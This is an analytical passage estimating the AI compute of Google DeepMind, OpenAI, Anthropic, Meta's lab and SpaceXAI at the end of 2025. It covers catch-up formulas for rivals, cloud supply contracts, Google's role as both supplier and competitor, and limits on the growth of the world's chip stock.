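Alphabet has since said more about its compute priorities, but it hasn't disclosed DeepMind's share. In an interview covered by Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, Pichai says that Cloud is forgoing revenue because Google reserves compute for frontier AI development. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) dates the interview to 20 October 2026 and reports that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on capacity. Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* notes that he did not disclose how much revenue Cloud was giving up.

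SemiAnalysis had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier. Tencent News's *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (2026) summarises its analysis, which followed a reorganisation of DeepMind's leadership. SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini and Google Cloud had long competed for compute and that Cloud had now won. It expected Cloud's revenue to grow faster as a result.

Cloud's revenue did grow faster. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports growth of 103% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 48% in the last quarter of 2025. That fits SemiAnalysis's account, but it also fits other explanations. Cloud's revenue now includes TPU sales, which don't use any of the chips Google runs itself. It also includes Gemini for businesses, whose compute Epoch counts as DeepMind's. Gemini's API traffic had more than tripled since the end of 2025.

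Both accounts could be partly true. DeepMind might have first claim on chips for its most important research while Cloud receives most of the new ones. DeepMind's compute would then grow even as its share fell. Pichai also has reason to reassure researchers and investors that Google is still competing at the frontier. His remarks are good evidence that Google hasn't starved DeepMind of compute, but they don't establish whether it has 35% or 60% of the running chips.

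### OpenAI's power and spending

OpenAI's figure is better supported because it is based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. OpenAI mostly rents its chips under contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that one year's chips are still in use the next and that only the added power runs newer ones.

This gives about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts during 2025, much of it for Blackwell chips, so the new capacity provided over 1,000 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.36 million H100e. Adding the 384,000 from the end of 2024 gives 1.74 million.

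Rounding has little effect on OpenAI's 2025 figure. An error of 0.05 gigawatts would be less than 3% of that total, compared with a quarter of the 2023 total. Whether OpenAI reported IT power or facility power matters more. If it reported facility power, which Epoch thinks unlikely, OpenAI would have had clearly less compute than the median estimate for DeepMind.

OpenAI's spending offers a separate check. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it reached about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch divides that rate by rental prices at the time and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. This implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

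The close agreement with 1.74 million is some evidence that OpenAI was counting only computing equipment. But the method is less precise than this agreement suggests. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power figures do. Epoch prefers the power figures because they are for a specific date, while annual spending must be converted into a year-end rate.

Nvidia's annual report also mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, which suggests that OpenAI was a very large user of Nvidia chips, but Nvidia didn't give an amount.

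### Anthropic's power, as estimated by OpenAI

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. The main estimate, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI compared the two companies' capacity to argue that its lead was growing. OpenAI therefore had a reason to give a low figure for Anthropic, and it may not have known the true number.

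Epoch AI allows for this with an interval from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also accounts for Anthropic's unusual mix of chips. About 52% of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. The average is roughly 865 H100e per megawatt, so the model's median of 1,377 megawatts corresponds to 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers this total only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

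Amazon's data centres provide much of Anthropic's compute. Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 at its Indiana campus at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. It rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere too, so a total of around 1 million H100e is plausible.

Anthropic's spending suggests it has somewhat less than 1.19 million H100e. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI, but by the memo's figures it had 74% as much power. Much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year, so that it paid for those chips for only a few months. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its spending in the first quarter of 2026 at around $3 billion, or $12 billion a year. At that rate, 1.19 million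 H100e would cost only about $1.15 an hour each.

Contracts for Nvidia chips cost about $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, $12 billion a year buys roughly 0.86 to 1.05 million H100e. Trainium and TPUs are cheaper, so 1.19 million H100e is still possible, but the spending fits the lower half of Epoch's interval better. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI understated its rival's compute.

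### Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI estimates Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute the same way as DeepMind's. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 74%, or 1.72 million, were running. The lab had an estimated 52% of these, or about 0.89 million. Rented chips add roughly 90,000 H100e, for a total of 1.0 million.

The 52% is another guess, with an interval from 33% to 81%. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business rather than generative AI. The lab could still get more than half of the AI spending, because capex also covers things other than AI. For example, if 70% of capex went to AI and the core business took 51% of all capex, including everything unrelated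 to AI, recommendation systems would get 21% of capex, or 30% of the AI spending.

Estimating SpaceXAI's compute takes much less guesswork, because at the end of 2025 it had not yet started renting its data centres to other developers and there is no parent company's share to guess. Its Colossus 1 data centre then had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. Other sites and rented chips add about 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI's description of the method gives a median of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

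### Models that cloud companies serve

Many businesses use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which runs the models on its own chips. It is debatable whether those chips belong in the developer's total.

Chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models earn money for the developer, as do the chips that serve its own products. But if the developer doesn't control the cloud companies' chips, which it may not, it can't move them to research when it wants to train a new model. It also earns less from them. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and since a new agreement in April 2026 it has received none.

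Epoch AI follows each company's accounts in deciding which chips to count. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Epoch thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude these chips too, but isn't sure. It includes the equivalent chips at Anthropic's cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them, records all the revenue and treats the partners' share as an expense.

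The two companies disagree about this accounting. OpenAI estimated that under OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been about $8 billion lower than the $30 billion Anthropic reported.

These chips were probably around 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners a revenue share of $360 million, which suggests that about $1 billion of its $4.5 billion in sales came through them. The chips' share of total compute was smaller than that share of sales because most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training.

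The effect could be larger for OpenAI. Including Microsoft's chips might add up to about 25%, which would raise OpenAI's total to 2.18 million H100e. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave 50% as an upper bound.

OpenAI has about 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic if these chips are counted for both companies, and about 1.6 times as much if they are left out for both. Epoch's mixed treatment gives 1.5 times, which makes Anthropic look slightly closer to OpenAI than either consistent rule would. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind changes more, from 0.16 million H100e to as much as 0.6 million.

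It makes sense to include the chips when estimating how many people and businesses a developer's models can serve, but it makes more sense to exclude those the developer can't redirect when judging who could train the largest model.

### Who had the most compute at the end of 2025

OpenAI was slightly more likely than DeepMind to have had the most compute. If the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the medians and intervals in Epoch's table imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind. Adding 25% to OpenAI's estimate to account for Microsoft's chips would raise that chance to just over 80%.

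A small error in DeepMind's share would be enough to reverse the order of DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI's median with 51% of Google's running chips instead of 46%, or with 46% if 76% of Google's chips had been running instead of 69%. Current evidence is not enough to tell which of these cases is correct.

For research and training alone, DeepMind may well have had as much compute as OpenAI, or more. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or around 900,000 H100e, for research and development in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence for a figure on the order of 1 million for DeepMind. However, most of DeepMind's chips are TPUs, so it would compare less favorably if TPUs train models more slowly than their peak speeds imply.

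The order of the other developers is clearer. Epoch AI considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and Anthropic's lower spending supports that. The intervals still leave roughly a one-in-five chance that Anthropic had more compute than DeepMind. Meta's lab would have needed nearly all of Meta's running chips to reach OpenAI's median, leaving almost none for recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

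Google has an advantage that these totals leave out. Its internal uses run mostly on TPUs, and Alphabet's chief financial officer says the company can move that capacity to where it needs it. Moving about 160,000 H100e, or just under 5% of Google's running chips, to DeepMind would have closed the gap between DeepMind's and OpenAI's medians. OpenAI would have had to rent the same amount from another company. But Google has promised part of its capacity to cloud customers under long contracts, and taking chips from advertising would put its largest source of revenue at risk.

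## How quickly rivals could close the gap

OpenAI probably had about as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but Google as a whole had almost twice as much running. Both companies' compute multiplies every year, so how long the gap lasts depends mostly on whose grows faster.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose a leader has L units of compute and multiplies it by a every year, while a rival has R units and multiplies it by b. After t years the leader has L × a^t and the rival has R × b^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

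years to parity = ln(L ÷ R) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, L ÷ R is the size of the gap, and b ÷ a is the factor by which it shrinks each year. A rival that grows no faster than the leader never catches up.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, a factor of 4.53. Google's running chips, including those it rents to others, went from 0.96 to 3.42 million, a factor of 3.56. So:

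ln(3.42 ÷ 1.74) ÷ ln(4.53 ÷ 3.56) = 0.676 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 2.8 years

At those rates, OpenAI would match Google in late 2028. Each would then have about 120 million H100e, six times the world's stock at the end of 2025. Neither is likely to grow that fast for that long, so the result is more useful as a measure of how fast the gap was closing in 2025 than as a forecast.

The gap also looks smaller when measured in months rather than chips. If Google's fleet grows by a factor of 3.56 a year, it doubles in ln(2) ÷ ln(3.56) = 0.55 years, so a twofold lead amounts to about six months of growth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly as much compute as Google had running in June of that year. If Google's new data centres all opened six months late and OpenAI's opened on time, Google would lose its lead.

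### How much the answer depends on the growth rates

The next table gives the years to parity, counted from the end of 2025, for other growth rates. The last column uses Google's 2025 growth rate, and the last row uses OpenAI's.

| OpenAI's yearly growth | Google grows 2.5-fold | Google grows 3-fold | Google grows 3.56-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 | never | never |
| 3.5-fold | 2.0 | 4.4 | never |
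| 4-fold | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 4.53-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Lowering OpenAI's growth by about 12%, from 4.53 to 4, roughly doubles the wait from 2.8 to 5.8 years. Small changes in either growth rate have large effects when the two rates are similar, because the formula divides by the logarithm of b ÷ a, which is then close to zero.

The growth rates for 2025 aren't known that precisely. Epoch's spending-based estimates for OpenAI are 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. That is 3.2-fold growth, which is slower than Google's, so OpenAI would never catch up at those rates. Epoch has good reasons to prefer the power figures, but whether OpenAI catches up at all shouldn't depend on the method. Google's running fleet at the end of 2024 could also have been as large as 1.29 million H100e, in which case it grew only 2.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI would need 1.3 years to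 catch up.

About 1.11 million of Google's 3.42 million H100e probably served Cloud customers, some of whom are Google's rivals. Excluding those chips, Google had 2.31 million H100e, and at 2025 growth rates OpenAI would pass it in 1.2 years, early in 2027.

Anthropic appears to be catching up faster than OpenAI. Epoch's median estimates of its compute are 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million at the end of 2025. At that 5.7-fold growth rate, it would match Google in about 2.3 years. But the first estimate is based on Anthropic's spending and the second on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity, and Anthropic's spending rose only 2.7-fold between the two years. Its spending in early 2026 is more consistent with a total of 0.86 to 1.05 million H100e, and from that starting point it would take between 3.4 and almost 10 years to match Google. Meta's lab grew about 4-fold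 in 2025, a rate at which it would take 10 years to match Google. SpaceXAI grew 3.1-fold and was falling further behind.

These rates may not last. Compute growth at OpenAI and Anthropic depends on their revenue, which has been growing 3- or 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the natural expectation that this growth will slow to 2-fold, then 50%, then 20–30% a year as the companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. OpenAI may stay behind Google indefinitely if it slows down before catching up.

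### What OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026

In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. If spending rises steadily over the year to reach that total, and OpenAI pays the same price it seems to have paid in late 2025, about $1.70 per H100e-hour, it would have around 5.5 to 6 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 3.2 to 3.5 times what it had a year earlier.

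Power forecasts imply a similar number. Epoch AI cites third parties who expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI filled its new capacity with Blackwell chips, its compute would grow 3.2- to 3.9-fold, to 5.5–6.7 million H100e. Epoch itself expects about 4-fold growth.

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts of power. Epoch takes 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean power growing 2.5-fold a year. Computing capacity per megawatt has been rising by about 40% a year, so compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, to roughly 21 million H100e at the end of 2027. That would be slightly more than the whole world owned two years earlier.

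Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. As late as February 2026, according to taekim, its chief executive Dario Amodei said the company was spending somewhat less than some other players. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives yearly growth rates of 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. If OpenAI's spending rose smoothly through 2026, it reached about $55 billion a year by the third quarter, and Anthropic was spending almost three-quarters as much, up from 42% in 2025.

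Spending has probably grown faster than compute, though, because prices have gone up. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e and cost about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Large buyers paid $1.30 to $1.60 in long contracts signed in August 2025.

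Of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute, about $15 billion goes to SpaceX for all of the Colossus 1 data centre (280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. At $1.15 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, the other $25 billion would pay for 1.8 to 2.5 million H100e. Adding Colossus 1, Anthropic had at least 2.1 to 2.8 million H100e in the third quarter, or 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to annual growth of 2.4- to 3.8-fold, which is fast but slower than the growth in its spending. The forecast of 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year also looks optimistic, since this much compute needs only 2 to 3 gigawatts.

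### What Google added in 2026

Google's capex is growing faster than it did in 2025. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $24 billion a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK. It expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, about 2.2 times the roughly $90 billion it spent in 2025. The other hyperscalers don't seem to be gaining on Google. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex was growing about 70% a year, with similar growth planned for 2026. If the group grows by 70% and Google by 120%, the others must be growing by less than 70%.

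A rough calculation converts this capex into chips. Google's stock of owned compute rose by about 3.6 million H100e in 2025. Spending 2.2 times as much in 2026 on chips that are 30% more cost-effective would add about 10.5 million. That would bring the total to 15.4 million, or 3.1 times the end-2025 figure.

TPU shipments suggest that Google's stock of compute will grow less than its capex implies. Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. If first-quarter shipments were no higher than the second's, and fourth-quarter shipments rise by 30% in line with Broadcom's revenue forecast, the year's total is at most 6.6 million. If Anthropic gets between none and a third of these, and Google's purchases of Nvidia chips grow with its capex, Google's stock grows 2.3- to 2.8-fold. Some of the capex presumably pays for land, buildings and equipment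 that won't hold chips until 2027, which would explain the difference.

If Google's compute grows 2.3- to 3.1-fold, it would have 7.9 to 10.6 million H100e running at the end of 2026, compared with 5.5 to 6.7 million for OpenAI. Google would then have 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as OpenAI, down from almost twice as much. So the gap is probably still closing, but perhaps very slowly.

Google's position looks worse when DeepMind alone is compared with OpenAI. If DeepMind's share of Google's chips has stayed the same, it will have 3.6 to 4.9 million H100e at the end of 2026, clearly less than OpenAI. Alphabet's accounts give no sign that DeepMind's share has risen a lot. Alphabet-level activities, an expense item that is mainly shared AI research, cost $7.66 billion in the third quarter, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. That is about 80% more than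 the quarterly average for 2025, while OpenAI's compute spending has tripled and Anthropic's has quadrupled. This spending comparison is loose, because Alphabet's item covers more than compute and leaves out the cost of serving Gemini.

Alphabet hasn't given a capex figure for 2027. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, expects capex to "increase significantly" and promised details with the fourth-quarter results. The only number in circulation is $300 billion, which an investor quoted in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) said could scare the market. At that level, the same kind of calculation gives Google 25 to 36 million H100e at the end of 2027, with perhaps 17 to 25 million running. OpenAI's forecast works out to about 21 million, in the middle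 of the range for Google's running H100e.

OpenAI could therefore match Google's entire operating fleet around the end of 2027 if it meets an ambitious internal forecast and Google stops at $300 billion. Neither is certain, and total supply may be too small to give both companies the compute they want. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considers financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

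Google has some reason to restrain its spending. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter and −$5.9 billion in the second. Cai and Sriram report that it had never been negative before in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company. But Alphabet still held $265 billion in cash and marketable securities, and it raised about $41 billion during the quarter by selling bonds and shares.

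Alphabet's existing commitments also make a sharp slowdown unlikely. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started. The purchase commitments run past 2031 and cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, but they are more than four times the capex planned for 2026.

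### Who supplies whom

OpenAI and Anthropic can only grow this fast if other companies build for them. Most of those companies compete with them, with each other, or both.

Anthropic's largest new source of compute is Google's own chip, the TPU. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, and Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal that October. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity starting in 2027, with Broadcom supplying the infrastructure. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes this as Anthropic's largest compute commitment up to then. At the efficiency of Google's recent TPUs, 3.5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s, roughly as much compute as Google had in operation at the end of 2025.

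Broadcom also helps its customers pay. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. They closed the first $35 billion in financing in June 2026, for 1 gigawatt that Anthropic was already installing. Broadcom has also begun shipping a chip it developed with OpenAI. Constellation Research reports rising shipments of this chip, Meta's custom chips and TPUs for Anthropic.

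| Customer | Supplier | Capacity or value | Dates | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Indiana campus | About 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, plus about 200,000 in the first half of 2026 | Since 2025 | Running | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Several gigawatts, of which 1 GW of Trainium in 2026 | Signed April 2026 | Contracted | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | At least 1 million TPUs | Confirmed October 2025 | Deliveries under way | SemiAnalysis |
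| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | From 2027 | Contracted, with conditions | City AM |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | All of Colossus 1 (280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2, for $15 billion a year | Agreed May 2026 | Running | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Chips that serve Claude to Microsoft's cloud customers | – | Running | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and Oracle | Two of its three main suppliers | Long-term contracts | Running | Epoch AI |
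| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22 billion | Signed 2025 | Running | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Google | – | Signed 2025 | Contracted | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Amazon | – | Signed February 2026 | Contracted | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Broadcom, OpenAI's own chip | Part of the 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic | To the end of 2028 | First chips shipped, rest planned | CRN |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | 2026 to 2031 | Partly running in early 2026 | Epoch AI |
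| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years | Signed August 2025 | Contracted | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Oracle | $20 billion | Reported September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Nebius, a cloud company | $3 billion over five years | Signed 2025 | Contracted | Epoch AI |
| Google | SpaceX | 110,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), for $11 billion a year | From October 2026 | Contracted | Epoch AI |

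Dollar values and gigawatts in such announcements are hard to compare because a contract's value covers several years and the capacity usually arrives in stages. CoreWeave's quarterly reports give an idea of the delay. Its second-largest customer, almost certainly OpenAI, brought in about $400 million in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $1.6 billion, on contracts worth $22 billion. Meta was spending at most a third of the yearly amount its CoreWeave deal implied.

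Oracle also contributed less in 2025 than the publicity about Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, might suggest. Epoch AI notes that the only operating Stargate campus, Oracle's in Abilene, Texas, is less powerful than the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic.

SpaceX is unusual in renting out compute even though its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, was already behind. Its two Colossus data centres had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left about 1.1 million or less for SpaceXAI. The Google deal takes away another 280,000, and SpaceX also rents a smaller amount to Reflection AI, a start-up, for $150 million a month. The three tenants together pay about $28 billion a year. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so SpaceXAI's own compute can still increase. But SpaceX has in effect judged that a large part of its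 chips earn more rented to Anthropic and Google than training Grok.

### Google as supplier and competitor

Google competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but it also rents and sells TPUs to Anthropic and has cloud contracts with the other two. It earns money from every TPU it supplies to Anthropic, but DeepMind can't use those chips.

By supplying compute to Cloud customers, Google has already given up a clear lead over OpenAI. If it had given DeepMind the 1.11 million H100e that those customers were using at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had about 2.7 million, over 50% more than OpenAI. Google could give up a larger advantage in 2027, when Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts begin to arrive. Anthropic also has an edge in coding, the part of the market that has grown fastest. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded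 in July that Google has catching up to do in coding.

Google has other uses for at least some of the chips it rents out. In July Pichai described the company as "supply-constrained", according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* reports him saying that Google allocates capacity to frontier models first, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and to Cloud customers last. But Google can only apply that order to capacity it hasn't already promised to someone.

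Google Cloud has already sold more for the next two years than it would deliver at its current rate. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet said it signed more cloud deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to deliver, then nearly doubled in a single quarter to over $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*. By September 2026 it was $561 billion. Alphabet expects to deliver more than 55% of this within two years, or about $155 billion a year, while Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $123 billion at an annual rate.

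Google Cloud pays for a good part of Alphabet's construction. Its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion in the third quarter, equal to over a fifth of Alphabet's capex. Advertising revenue grew only 11%. Without its outside customers, Google would have to build less or borrow more. Outside orders also spread the cost of designing each TPU generation over more chips and make Google a more important customer for Broadcom, which has agreed to develop and supply TPUs through 2031.

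Anthropic might not have slowed much either if Google had refused to supply it. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and in 2026 it found another large supplier, SpaceX, within months. Without Google, it would have paid more and waited longer for some of its compute, and part of Google's revenue would have gone to Amazon or Microsoft. Google would have kept more chips for DeepMind, but DeepMind would have needed to use them to build better models or increase sales to make up for the lost income.

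Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what Google is short of. If it is short of TPUs, each one that goes to Anthropic is one DeepMind can't use. If it is short of buildings and power, selling TPUs that Anthropic installs elsewhere takes little compute away from DeepMind. There is some evidence for the second case. Google is building up an inventory of TPUs to sell while paying SpaceX about three times the 2025 market price for GPUs that are already installed and powered. If Google were mainly short of chips, it would be more likely to keep the TPUs. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Google may have promised those TPUs to customers before it knew how scarce compute would become.

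Google still owns the TPUs it rents out and can use them itself when the contract ends, though they will be old by then. Any that it or Broadcom sells leave its fleet permanently. Cai and Sriram report that Alphabet has begun to book revenue from selling complete TPU systems, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, calls these sales a meaningful contributor to his business. As sales grow, Google's share of the world's compute could fall even while TPUs' share rises.

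### What long contracts do to a host's power

Long contracts make it difficult for Google to hold Anthropic back, even though Google owns many of the chips Anthropic depends on. Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis considers five years typical for large cloud deals, so a tenant that signed such a deal in 2025 has its capacity until about 2030. If the price is fixed, the host can't raise it when compute becomes scarce. A tenant that agreed in 2025 to pay $1.50 per H100e-hour now pays a third of the $4.50 that Google pays on its SpaceX lease.

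A host has more power over new capacity than over capacity already under contract. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the chips a developer has today will be only 8% of what it has in two years, so existing contracts protect very little of its future position. A host that declined to expand could slow a tenant quite soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have guarded against this by signing for capacity years ahead and using several suppliers. OpenAI, for example, has added Google and Amazon to its earlier hosts.

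Contract conditions also matter, and few are public. According to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*, Broadcom disclosed in a filing that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on its continued commercial success. This condition protects the suppliers if Anthropic runs out of money, but it wouldn't let Google cut Anthropic off for succeeding as a competitor.

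Google also depends on its customers. Rijo reports that Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and would have to pay if the tenants could not. If a large customer failed, Google would have to honour guarantees and would lose part of its backlog. The failure would also free up chips for DeepMind, but Google would have to pay for them without the revenue that was supposed to cover their cost.

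## What limits the growth of compute for everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep multiplying their compute only if they can rent more chips. So far there have been enough, because most of the world's AI compute was used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest frontier developers together used less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. While that remains so, these developers can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they can no longer increase their share, they can grow only as fast as the stock does.

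### How much room the developers have left

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The medians for the five developers in Epoch AI's later data add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The 51% is probably too high, because with a longer delay Google's and Meta's labs would have had fewer chips too. If 69% of all companies' chips were running, as Epoch assumes for Google's, the five developers had 44% of the running chips.

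OpenAI and Anthropic alone had between 18% and 24%. The chips that the five developers don't use go to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

A simple formula gives the share after t years:

share(t) = share(0) × (developer growth ÷ world growth)^t

Both growth rates are yearly multiples. In Epoch AI's example, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.5 years and reaching about 80% within five. The next table applies the formula to other growth rates.

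| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Developers will reach a limit before they use 100% of AI compute, since Meta and Google won't switch off their advertising systems to free up chips unless someone makes it worthwhile. The five developers would also reach that limit sooner if they all grew quickly. Starting from 44% of AI compute, they would use all of it in less than three years at Epoch's growth rates.

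DeepMind's situation is different because much of its growth could come from chips Google already has. It used slightly under half of Google's running chips, so it could in principle double its compute without Google buying more, but only by taking chips from cloud customers and advertising.

### How fast the world's compute grows

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about 6-fold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

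Epoch AI's earlier, often-quoted estimate was 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It came from fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022. The 2023 surge probably made that trend steeper than growth in the slower years that followed. Sales in Epoch AI's table add up to about 90,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 for the last quarter of 2023, almost six times as much. Over four years, 3.3-fold annual growth gives three times as much as 2.5-fold growth.

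These figures describe only new chips, but if the trend continues, the growth rate of the total stock will converge with that of new chips. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100e, so companies added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total.

With a one-quarter delay, about 42 million of these would be running at the end of 2026. OpenAI should have 5.5 to 6.7 million by then, and Anthropic 2.9 to 4.5 million if it keeps up its recent pace. Together they would have 20–27% of the total, up from 18% a year earlier on the same basis. The two companies are therefore using up their room to grow about as fast as in Epoch's example, and still have most of it left.

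### Chips and packaging

An AI chip needs three scarce components. TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to the logic. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the bottleneck has moved between these components.

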